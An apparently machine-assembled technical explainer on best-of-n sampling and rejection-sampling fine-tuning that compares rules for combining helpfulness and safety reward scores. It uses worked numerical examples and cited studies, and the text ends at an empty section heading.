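# Best-of-n and Rejection Sampling with Several Quality Scores

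## Choosing among sampled answers

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model answers the same prompt n times, a second program scores each answer, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning begins the same way but then trains the model on the highest-scoring answers, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar answers on the first attempt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, describes this method as among the "most widely used yet least documented" in the field.

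Both methods need a score, and developers usually have several because they want answers to be helpful, safe, and perhaps factually correct or in a required format. The best answer in the pool can differ from one score to another, so developers have to decide how to combine the scores.

### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36. Because each draw is random, a second run on the same prompt will usually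 produce a different answer. The n answers sampled independently for one prompt form the candidate pool. The model that produces them, before any selection or further training, is the reference model.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much the answers vary. The software divides the logarithm of each token's probability by the temperature, then converts the results back to probabilities that sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 have odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1 at temperature 2 and 16 to 1 at temperature 0.5. A higher temperature produces more unusual answers, both good and bad, and selection can pick out the good ones. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it trained its chat models of that name, reports that the best temperature for sampling between 10 and 100 answers from the trained chat model was 1.2 to 1.3, and that the best value changed during training.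 Because temperature affects the distribution of answers, it is part of the definition of the reference model.

### Reward models

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs a single score. To train it, they collect comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. People find comparing answers much easier than writing an ideal one.

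To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A as

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −ln P(preferred answer over rejected answer). The loss for a pair is 0.13 when the model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it two points lower, so the second case produces a larger correction.

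The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, add that because people compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt fits the comparisons just as well. Suppose two answers about tax law score 3 and 1, and two poems score 8 and 6. The model predicts the same 88% preference within each pair, but the scores are not evidence that the worse poem, at 6, is better than the better tax answer, at 3. In practice a single network scores every prompt, so the constants are unlikely to be arbitrary, but the data don't determine them. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how to learn the strength of preferences, comparisons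 between scores are meaningful only where similar training comparisons connect the items.

Best-of-n works even when scores aren't comparable across prompts, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. But a fixed threshold, such as "reject every answer with a safety score below 2", may then be strict on one prompt and lax on another. To make scores comparable, Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers and use an estimate of the score that 85% of answers fall below.

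Reward models also make more mistakes on some qualities than on others. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, tests most subjects by having a reward model pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The model with the best average was right 96.7% of the time on safety prompts, but only 66.3% of the time when judging whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on standard tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Models with higher average benchmark scores tended to choose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

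### Returning the best answer, or training on it

Best-of-n samples n answers from the reference model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. In an early large example, *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and write long answers with references. They then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning to earn higher scores from the same reward model, judges preferred its answers to the original model's only 58% of the time.

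The gains shrink as n grows. If no two answers tie, the highest-scoring of n independent answers falls on average at the n/(n + 1) point of the reference model's score distribution. This is the 80th percentile for n = 4, the 94th for n = 16, and the 98th for n = 64. Each fourfold increase in n quadruples the compute needed for generation but raises the average rank by less than the one before. How much a gain in rank improves quality depends on how widely the answers differ.

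Rejection-sampling fine-tuning pays this cost once, during training. Lambert lays it out as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a trained reward model.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score all the answers and select the best.
4. Train the model on the selected answers with the ordinary supervised loss, which raises the probability of each token in them.

Step 3 leaves a choice open. Lambert's worked example has five prompts with four answers each, and these scores:

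| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Taking the best answer to each prompt selects answers scoring 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest-scoring answers overall selects two from the third prompt and none from the fifth. The second method compares scores across prompts, but Bradley-Terry training does not make those scores comparable. Adding 1 to every score in the last row would not change any predicted preference, but four of the five selected answers would then come from the fifth prompt.

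A developer can also train on the best sample only if it scores high enough. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a recommender system that learns to write out its reasoning before recommending items. For each training case, a teacher model writes several pieces of reasoning. Each piece's score is how much it raises the log-probability of the correct item over a prediction from the user's history alone. The developers keep the top piece only if its score is positive, so cases where no reasoning helps add nothing to the training data.

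The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it has a stricter meaning. A statistician who cannot sample from a target distribution directly samples from an easier one and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of the target to the easier distribution at that point. The accepted draws then follow the target exactly. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) adapts this rule to language models by accepting an answer with score r with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among the candidates and β sets how strict the rule is. With β = 1, the top answer always passes and an answer one point below it passes 37% of the time. Best-of-n has no random acceptance step. Whether it keeps an answer depends on the other answers in the pool, and the result does not follow a target distribution chosen in advance.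 Nakano and colleagues nevertheless call their best-of-n procedure rejection sampling, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, list the two names as synonyms. A pass-or-fail filter does fit the statistical meaning, because it accepts each answer with probability one or zero, and the accepted answers follow the reference model's distribution restricted to answers that pass.

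### Distance, overoptimization and trade-offs

Selection changes how often each answer appears, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the size of the change. If the reference model produces answer y with probability π₀(y), and the selection procedure returns it with probability π(y), then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, a brief one with probability 0.8 and a detailed one with probability 0.2, and a score that favors the detailed one. Best-of-2 returns the brief answer only when both draws are brief, which happens with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The detailed answer's share rises to 0.36, and the divergence is 0.36 · ln(0.36/0.2) + 0.64 · ln(0.64/0.8) = 0.07 nats. With n = 8 the detailed answer's share reaches 0.83 and the divergence 0.92.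 A procedure that always returned the detailed answer would sit at ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and no amount of further sampling could go beyond that. KL divergence measures only how far the distribution has moved. The arithmetic would be the same if the detailed answer were the worse one.

A reward model only approximates what people want, so the top answer in a large pool may rank first because of an error in the score. Overoptimization is selection so strong that the measured score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimized against other reward models trained on its preferences. The gold score at first rose like the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. Developers therefore often treat KL divergence as a budget. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad,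 El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how large that budget should be. In a simplified model where true quality follows a bell curve, they prove that the achievable gain grows as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the budget in nats and M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit this form closely, both for best-of-n and for other optimization methods. By their bounds, ten times as many comparisons justify increasing the budget by only about one to two nats.

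Using two scores adds a difficulty, because an answer can be better on one and worse on the other. Nakano and colleagues note that on a test of resistance to common misconceptions, "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. Their best model gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. Suppose one selection rule yields answers that are 70% helpful and 95% safe, a second yields 80% and 90%, and a third yields 75% and 88%. There is no reason to use the third, because the second is better on both scores. The scores alone don't determine whether the first or the second is better. Those two lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no score can rise without another falling.

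### Why developers keep the scores apart

For *Llama 2*, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two qualities can conflict, although a single model trained on overall preference would have avoided the need to balance several scores. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, may be helpful to the person who asked but are still unsafe. Meta also gave its annotators separate guidelines for each quality. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched the annotators' choices 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model had a much smaller lead, 64.5% to 62.8%, so the split seems to have helped judgments of helpfulness more than judgments of safety. *MART* (2023), a method that trains a model against automatically written attacks, selects its training answers on both scores because emphasizing safety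 alone can make a model overly conservative.

Some requirements are also pass or fail, and a comparative score handles them badly. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. The annotator still picked a winner, so the reward model learned to prefer one unsafe answer to another. Best-of-n with such a score will return the least bad answer even when none is acceptable. Computer code can often be checked directly. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing real software in September 2025, it sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the existing tests it could see, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. The success rate was 82.0%, compared with 77.2% for single attempts. These figures do not separate the filter's contribution from the scoring model's.

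The units of the scores also affect a plain sum. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other, so 90% agreement corresponds to 2.2 points and 60% agreement to 0.4. A quality on which annotators agree will have widely spread scores and will dominate the sum, whether or not it matters more. A sum also lets strength on one quality offset weakness on another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats the reference answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities, while another does so 99% of the time on one quality and 45% on the other. Measured from the reference answers, both have raw scores that add up to 4.4, so the sum doesn't distinguish the consistently good answer from the uneven one.

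The choice of rule can decide which answer wins. Here is an invented pool of three, with both scores out of ten:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Sum with helpfulness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 13 | 17 |

C has the highest plain sum, but doubling the weight on helpfulness puts A first, the least safe of the three. A developer who rejects answers with a safety score below 5 and then takes the most helpful one left gets B. Is it better to filter on some scores and rank by another, or to rank by a sum of them all?

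## Ways to select on several scores

Rules for selecting on several scores differ mainly in how far a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. Adding the scores puts no limit on this, while a filter rejects any answer that fails it, however well the answer scores on other qualities.

Suppose a pool holds four answers to one prompt, and two reward models score each answer for helpfulness (h) and safety (s). On both scales, 0 is the score of a reference answer that the developer considers just good enough.

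| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 |
| D | −1 | 4 |

A is extremely helpful, but by the Bradley-Terry formula a judge would find it safer than the reference answer only 12% of the time. D is safe but unhelpful. B is fairly good on both scores, and C is helpful but barely safe enough.

The next table applies the main rules to this pool. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), gives the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer scoring z points above the reference answer beats it.

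| Rule | Definition | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds with a random pick | keep answers with h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0, then draw one | B or C |
| Filter on safety, rank by helpfulness | keep answers with s ≥ 0, then take the highest h | C |
| Filter on helpfulness, rank by safety | keep answers with h ≥ −2, then take the highest s | D |
| Equal sum | take the highest h + s | A |
| Log-sigmoid sum | take the highest ln σ(h) + ln σ(s) | B |
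| Switch | score each answer by s if s < 0 and by h otherwise, then take the highest | C |

### Thresholds and filter-then-rank

The strictest rule sets a threshold for every score and picks at random among the answers that reach all of them. With scores r₁ to r_m and thresholds τ₁ to τ_m, an answer y passes if

r_i(y) ≥ τ_i for every i from 1 to m.

With both thresholds at 0, A fails on safety and D fails on helpfulness, so the rule returns B or C with equal probability. A high score on one measure can't make up for failing the other. Exceeding a threshold by a wider margin doesn't improve an answer's chance either, so an answer with 0.1 on both scores would be as likely to be returned as B. MART selects training answers with two such thresholds, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

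Filter-then-rank replaces the random pick with a ranking. A filter score decides which answers pass, and a separate ranking score r decides which of them to return:

y* = the answer with the highest r(y) among those with s(y) ≥ τ.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) define this rule formally and call it "constrained Best-of-N". Their version returns nothing if no answer passes.

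The selected response depends heavily on which score is used as the filter. A safety threshold of 0 removes A, and C then wins on helpfulness, although its safety score is barely above the threshold. A helpfulness threshold of −2 removes nothing, so the ranking by safety selects D, which is less helpful than the reference answer. A filter score has no influence above its threshold, so under the safety filter C beats B by 1.5 points of helpfulness even though B scores 1.3 points higher on safety.

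The filter and the ranking can each use several scores. Google's dialogue model LaMDA, which *LaMDA* (2022) describes, predicts ratings of its own candidate answers. The system drops candidates whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the rest by

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

Google gave sensibleness three times the weight of the other two because this worked well on all its measures. An answer with probabilities 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 scores 3.5, just above the 3.4 of an answer with 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. A vivid answer can therefore make up for being slightly less sensible, but not for being unsafe.

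A threshold applies to each answer separately. *Safety Game* (2025) proposes limiting the average risk of the returned answers instead, and having the system pick among candidates at random with probabilities that meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the pool has one answer with a 2% estimated risk and a more helpful one with a 30% risk. A 10% threshold excludes the second answer, but a 10% limit on average risk lets the system return it 28% of the time, since 0.72 · 0.02 + 0.28 · 0.30 is just under 0.10. On 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of how models handle unsafe requests, this method selected safe answers 419 times. Filter-then-rank, with the same safety classifier and the best fixed threshold, selected them 338 times. The difference came from answers that the classifier rated 10% to 50% likely to be unsafe but that people judged to be safe, so the gain depends on the classifier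 overestimating risk in that range. On ordinary requests, where every candidate had a low risk, the two methods gave similar results.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum turns all the scores into one:

S(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … + w_m r_m(y),

where the weights are fixed, none is negative, and they usually add up to one. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between the scores. With equal weights, one point of helpfulness is worth one point of safety at every level. A is 2.2 points less safe than C but 3 points more helpful, so it wins with a total of 4, against 3.2 for C and 3 for both B and D. Once the weight on safety exceeds 0.54, the winner changes to D, and no choice of weights selects B or C.

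Weights have a clear meaning only if the scores have comparable units. DeepMind trained the chatbot Sparrow with reinforcement learning on the sum of a preference score and a rule-following score (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). The two scores had different ranges, so DeepMind first subtracted each score's running mean and divided by its running standard deviation. This gives the scores equal spread, but one may still matter more than the other.

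In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) set weights by reliability. They had a language model rate answers against ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping, and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when the ratings spread evenly over the scale. Ratings with higher entropy matched human preferences less often, with a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. The method therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its ratings. Two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 2 would get weights of 0.68 and 0.32. On a benchmark of safety comparisons, these weights did better than equal or random ones. The weights reflect only how well each score tracks human judgment, so the developer still has to decide how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

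### How a penalty becomes a filter

A developer can limit compensation within a sum by adding a penalty for failing the safety threshold:

S(y) = h(y) − λ if s(y) < 0, and S(y) = h(y) otherwise.

When λ = 1, A still wins with 5 points to C's 3. When λ = 3 they tie, and with any larger penalty C wins. Once λ exceeds the widest gap in helpfulness between any two candidates, no failing answer can beat a passing one, so the most helpful passing answer wins. Filter-then-rank is therefore the limit of this sum as λ grows, except when every answer fails. In that case all the candidates lose the same λ, and the sum returns the most helpful of them, whereas the filter returns nothing.

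Increasing the weight λ in the sum h + λs, a form of Lagrangian score in optimization theory, eventually selects the safest answer, D, which is not how a filter behaves. To approach a filter, the penalty must apply only to answers below the safety threshold.

The penalty can also grow with the size of the shortfall. If we subtract λ for each point below the threshold, A scores 6 − 2λ and ranks below C once λ exceeds 1.5. An answer with the same helpfulness and a safety score of −0.01 would rank above C until λ reached 300. This leniency may be sensible when the safety score is noisy, because a difference between −0.01 and 0.01 then means very little. This penalty would be a poor way to enforce a rule that allows no exceptions.

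Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) combine such a penalty with diminishing returns in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They object that plain sums give too little weight to a dangerously low score and too much to further gains on a score that is already satisfactory. In the version that did best in their search, a safety score below 0 counts double, and one above 0 counts as ln(1 + s). Adding the untransformed helpfulness score gives totals of 2.0 for A, 2.4 for B, 3.2 for C and 0.6 for D, so C is selected here without a filter.

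They tested the transformation in reinforcement learning with a model of two billion parameters. A larger language model compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the larger model judged them less harmful 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Without the double penalty, the trained model became evasive and much less helpful. Because a model can learn new behavior during training, these results don't show how well the same score would select from a fixed pool.

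### The log-sigmoid sum

Wang and colleagues derive their rule from the goal that an answer should be good on every quality at once. They count an answer as good on quality i if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. If the reference answer scores ref_i, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(good on i) = σ(r_i(y) − ref_i).

The separate scores do not determine the probability that an answer is good on all the qualities, because the judgments could depend on one another. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and answer, they are independent. The probabilities then multiply:

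P(good on all) = σ(r₁(y) − ref₁) · σ(r₂(y) − ref₂) · … · σ(r_m(y) − ref_m).

The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

ln P(good on all) = Σ ln σ(r_i(y) − ref_i).

The answer with the highest log-sigmoid sum is therefore the one most likely to be good on the first quality and the second and all the rest, which is why Wang and colleagues say that adding these scores acts as a logical AND. In the four-answer pool the references are already 0:

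| Answer | P(helpful enough) | P(safe enough) | Product | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| B | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.668 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.953 | 0.550 | 0.524 | −0.65 |
| D | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.264 | −1.33 |

Best-of-n doesn't need the logarithm, because the product ranks answers in the same order. The logarithm matters in reinforcement learning, where developers usually maximize the expected score minus γ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The ideal solution, called an exponential tilt, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(score/γ) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the score is ln P(good on all) and γ is 1, the tilt multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of being good on all qualities. By Bayes' rule, rescaling then gives the distribution of the reference model's answers given that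 they are good on all qualities.

The two judgments may not be independent. A judge who considers an answer harmful may for that reason also call it unhelpful, and the true joint probability would then differ from the product. Dependence would not change the winner in this pool, because two events with probabilities a and b happen together with a probability of at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. B's joint probability is therefore at least 0.635, and C's is at most 0.550. If the candidates were closer, the independence assumption could change the winner.

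The rule limits compensation because ln σ(z) is never above 0. A's safety score contributes −2.13 to its total, so the total can't exceed −2.13, however helpful A is. Raising its helpfulness from 3 to 6 adds only 0.05. But far below the reference, ln σ(z) is almost a straight line with a slope of one, so when every candidate is poor on every quality, the log-sigmoid sum behaves much like a plain sum and one quality can again make up for another.

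The reference values serve the same purpose as weights. If the developer raises the helpfulness reference from 0 to 3, B's chance of being helpful enough drops to 18% and C's to 50%. The products become 0.15 for B and 0.27 for C, so the method selects C.

Sparrow's developers had already used a similar product in 2022. The chatbot sampled eight candidates, four of them written with search results, and returned the one with the highest value of

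σ(preference score − average preference score) · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_n)^(1/n),

where p_i is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule i. The second factor is a geometric mean, so a near-certain violation of one rule pulls the whole score down. Sparrow's average came from a validation set and was the same for every prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues use a separate reference for each prompt.

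Multiplying scores has also worked well in training. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that work with images and text, and scores them on whether they decide correctly when to reason, on the reasoning itself and on the final answer. On three benchmarks, multiplying these scores gave results 2.3 to 3.3 points higher than averaging them. With averaging, a model could make up for bad reasoning with a correct final answer.

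### Testing the log-sigmoid sum on best-of-k

Wang and colleagues compared their rule with weighted sums using best-of-n, which they call best-of-k. They fine-tuned a small language model and sampled between 1 and 191 answers per prompt. Two reward models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the weighted sum, they tried weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, which was 0.5. For the log-sigmoid sum, they used the estimated median score of the model's own answers as the reference for each quality. A selected answer counted as a win only if a larger reward model, not used for selection, scored it above the median on both qualities.

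The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best weighted sum. With 191 candidates, it tended to select answers whose two scores were close together, while the weighted sum often selected answers that were much stronger on one quality. Both rules chose from samples from the same unmodified model, so the result does not depend on how well a training algorithm worked.

The comparison favored the weighted sum in one way, because the experimenters chose its weight by its results on the test. But the definition of a win closely matches what the log-sigmoid rule is designed to select for, including the medians as reference points. A developer who would accept a slightly below-median safety score for a large gain in helpfulness would count the wins differently. The larger reward model was also trained on the same collection of human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their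 errors.

Neither half of the transformation was enough by itself. In reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 made results worse. Best-of-n suggests why both are necessary. When scores are simply added, subtracting the same constant from every answer's score cannot change which answer wins. The log-sigmoid without the subtraction makes returns diminish from a point that depends on the arbitrary constant Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores.

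### Llama 2's switch

When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models, it combined the safety and helpfulness scores with a switch. Both scores ran from 0 to 1. The combined score was

R = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe answer or the safety score was below 0.15;
R = helpfulness score, otherwise.

Meta chose a threshold of 0.15 on this scale (−1.73 before the sigmoid) to filter unsafe answers. On its safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. The other 45% would have been scored on helpfulness, unless the prompt had a tag.

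Meta used this combined score for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization. It reversed the sigmoid on R, standardized the result, and subtracted a penalty for KL divergence. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the only method Meta used for the earlier versions of the chat model, it instead selected the answer that the best reward model available at the time scored highest.

If the threshold is 0 and the prompt has no tag, the switch gives answer A in the four-answer pool its safety score of −2, and gives B, C and D their helpfulness scores of 1.5, 3 and −1. C wins, as it does under filter-then-rank. If the prompt has a tag, the switch uses the safety score for every answer, and D wins.

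Unlike a filter, however, a switch puts safety scores and helpfulness scores in one ranking. Suppose the pool holds only A and a very safe answer with a helpfulness score of −3. The switch compares A's safety score of −2 with −3 and returns A, which is unsafe. This flaw can be worth accepting in reinforcement learning, because the switch rewards a model that still produces unsafe answers for making them less unsafe, whereas a strict filter treats all failing answers alike. Best-of-n doesn't need to distinguish between failing answers, since it can discard them.

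### Fixed and per-prompt thresholds

Bradley-Terry scores may not be comparable across prompts, so a developer can replace a fixed threshold with a quantile for each prompt, such as the 85th percentile of the scores given to the reference model's answers. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores shifts the quantile by the same amount, so the same answers pass.

Sampling many answers to every new prompt would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt alone. They assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, which let them calculate any quantile from these two values. The 75th percentile, for example, is about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean.

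A quantile threshold passes the same share of answers on every prompt, which is a serious drawback for safety. A median threshold passes half of the model's answers even when all are dangerous, and rejects half even when all are harmless. High quantiles also often reject every candidate. With a threshold at the 85th percentile and eight candidates, the chance that none passes is 0.85⁸, or 27%. The score of a stock refusal to the same prompt is a better safety threshold. It also shifts with the prompt's constant, but it does not become easier to reach when the model's answers get worse.

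Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how well fixed thresholds carry over from one set of prompts to another. For each of six reward models, they set a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the answers in the other half. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset, the thresholds kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Developers should therefore expect to reset a fixed threshold when they apply it to new kinds of prompts.

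Their second result shows that removing all differences between prompts can make the selection worse. They pooled the answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that each of the six reward models scored highest. People had rated these answers 3.20 to 3.33 on average on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When they first subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separately generated answers, the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtraction shifted the selection from prompts with good answers toward prompts with poor ones, without changing the order of the answers to any prompt. So although comparisons within a prompt leave its constant undetermined, these reward models had learned something useful about which prompts had better answers.

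Human ratings of single answers can supply this information directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some reward models to match each prompt's average rating and others to match only the rating differences between answers to the same prompt. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained to match averages selected answers from the pooled data that were rated 0.12 points higher. However, they correctly ordered two answers to the same prompt slightly less often (75.3% against 76.1%). A developer who filters across prompts and then ranks answers within each one may therefore do better with a different model for each step.

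### A reward model that can reject every answer

Comparisons can also reveal what is acceptable if the people making them may turn down all the answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add this choice, which economists call an outside option, and fix its score at 0. If the answers have scores R₁ to R_J, the model predicts that a person will choose answer i with probability

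P(i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J)),

and will reject them all with probability 1/(1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J)).

If two answers have scores of 1 and −1, the model predicts that people choose the first 67% of the time, the second 9% of the time and reject both 24% of the time. If both scores are two points lower, at −1 and −3, it predicts that people reject both 71% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts the same 88% preference for the first answer in both cases.

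People may demand more from the answer to a factual question than from a poem. Rho and Lee therefore treat the score as the answer's quality minus a standard C(x) that depends on the prompt x. The model learns only this difference, not C(x) itself. A score above 0 means that the answer is acceptable for its prompt, so the same threshold can be used for every prompt. Sparrow's training included an early form of this idea. Raters could mark all the answers in a comparison as low quality, and training then pushed those answers' scores below 0.

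Rho and Lee use the score to decide when to stop sampling. The system generates candidates in small batches and returns the best one found so far as soon as it reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0 favors speed. To favor reliability, the threshold rises with the number of candidates, because a larger pool gives more chances for a bad answer to get a high score by mistake. They collect scores on prompts where the model rarely gives an acceptable answer and choose τ_N so that

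F(τ_N)^N = F(0),

where F(t) is the share of those scores at or below t. The best of N such answers is then no more likely to pass than a single answer was at a threshold of 0. If 95% of the scores are below 0, the threshold for 16 candidates is the 99.7th percentile.

They tested this by having a small language model continue 1,000 film review openings in a positive tone. A false acceptance here is a continuation that passed the filter but was not positive. False acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with ordinary best-of-32. Two batches of 16 with the rising threshold cut them to 63, while average true quality dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466. With the threshold at 0, generation was over 22% faster on average.

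The test favored the method because a program replaced the human labelers and chose by the same formula that the reward model assumes. The program also gave the outside option the same value on every prompt. The results support stopping rules based on acceptability, but they don't show that the model can learn a different standard for each prompt.

### When no answer passes

If each answer passes the filter with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.2, that happens 41% of the time with 4 answers and 3% of the time with 16. Any rule with a filter must therefore specify what to do when every answer fails.

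The system can abstain, as in the definition by Wachi and colleagues. In a chat, abstaining usually means returning a stock refusal. *DIESEL* (2024) allows this at every token. If even the safest candidate for the next token scores below a threshold, the system stops and returns a refusal.

When no answer passes, a system can sample again. If each answer passes with probability p, sampling until one passes takes 1/p answers on average, which is 5 when p is 0.2 but 100 when p is 0.01, so developers need to set a limit. *SafeSpec* (2026) checks an answer one segment at a time. A segment below the safety threshold triggers a safety mode, whatever its quality. If a segment is safe but its quality is too low, the main model writes a new one.

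As further fallbacks, Rho and Lee suggest passing the request to a person or returning the best answer found. Returning the best answer requires deciding what "best" means when every candidate has failed. If the safety threshold for the four-answer pool were 5, none would pass. Choosing by helpfulness would then return A, the least safe of the four, and choosing by safety would return D.

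## The KL cost of filtering and ranking

For pools of the same size, best-of-n with a filter produces almost the same KL divergence from the reference model as ranking alone, unless pools often contain no passing answer. However, the filter changes how much of that divergence goes toward raising the ranking score.

Developers limit this movement partly to protect what the model can already do. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *InfAlign* that a KL penalty lets a model learn a new skill while keeping its existing ones, and they prove this for a simple class of models.

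### Best-of-n on a single score

Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score below it. Assume for now that no two answers tie and that every single answer has a tiny probability. A random answer from the reference model is then equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its rank has a constant density of 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

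n · u^(n−1).

With n = 4, best-of-n makes a top-scoring answer four times as likely as under the reference model, and a median-scoring answer half as likely.

This density is also the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for an answer of rank u, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du.

The last integral is −1/n, so

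KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. For large n, each doubling of the pool adds about 0.69 nats.

### When single answers are likely

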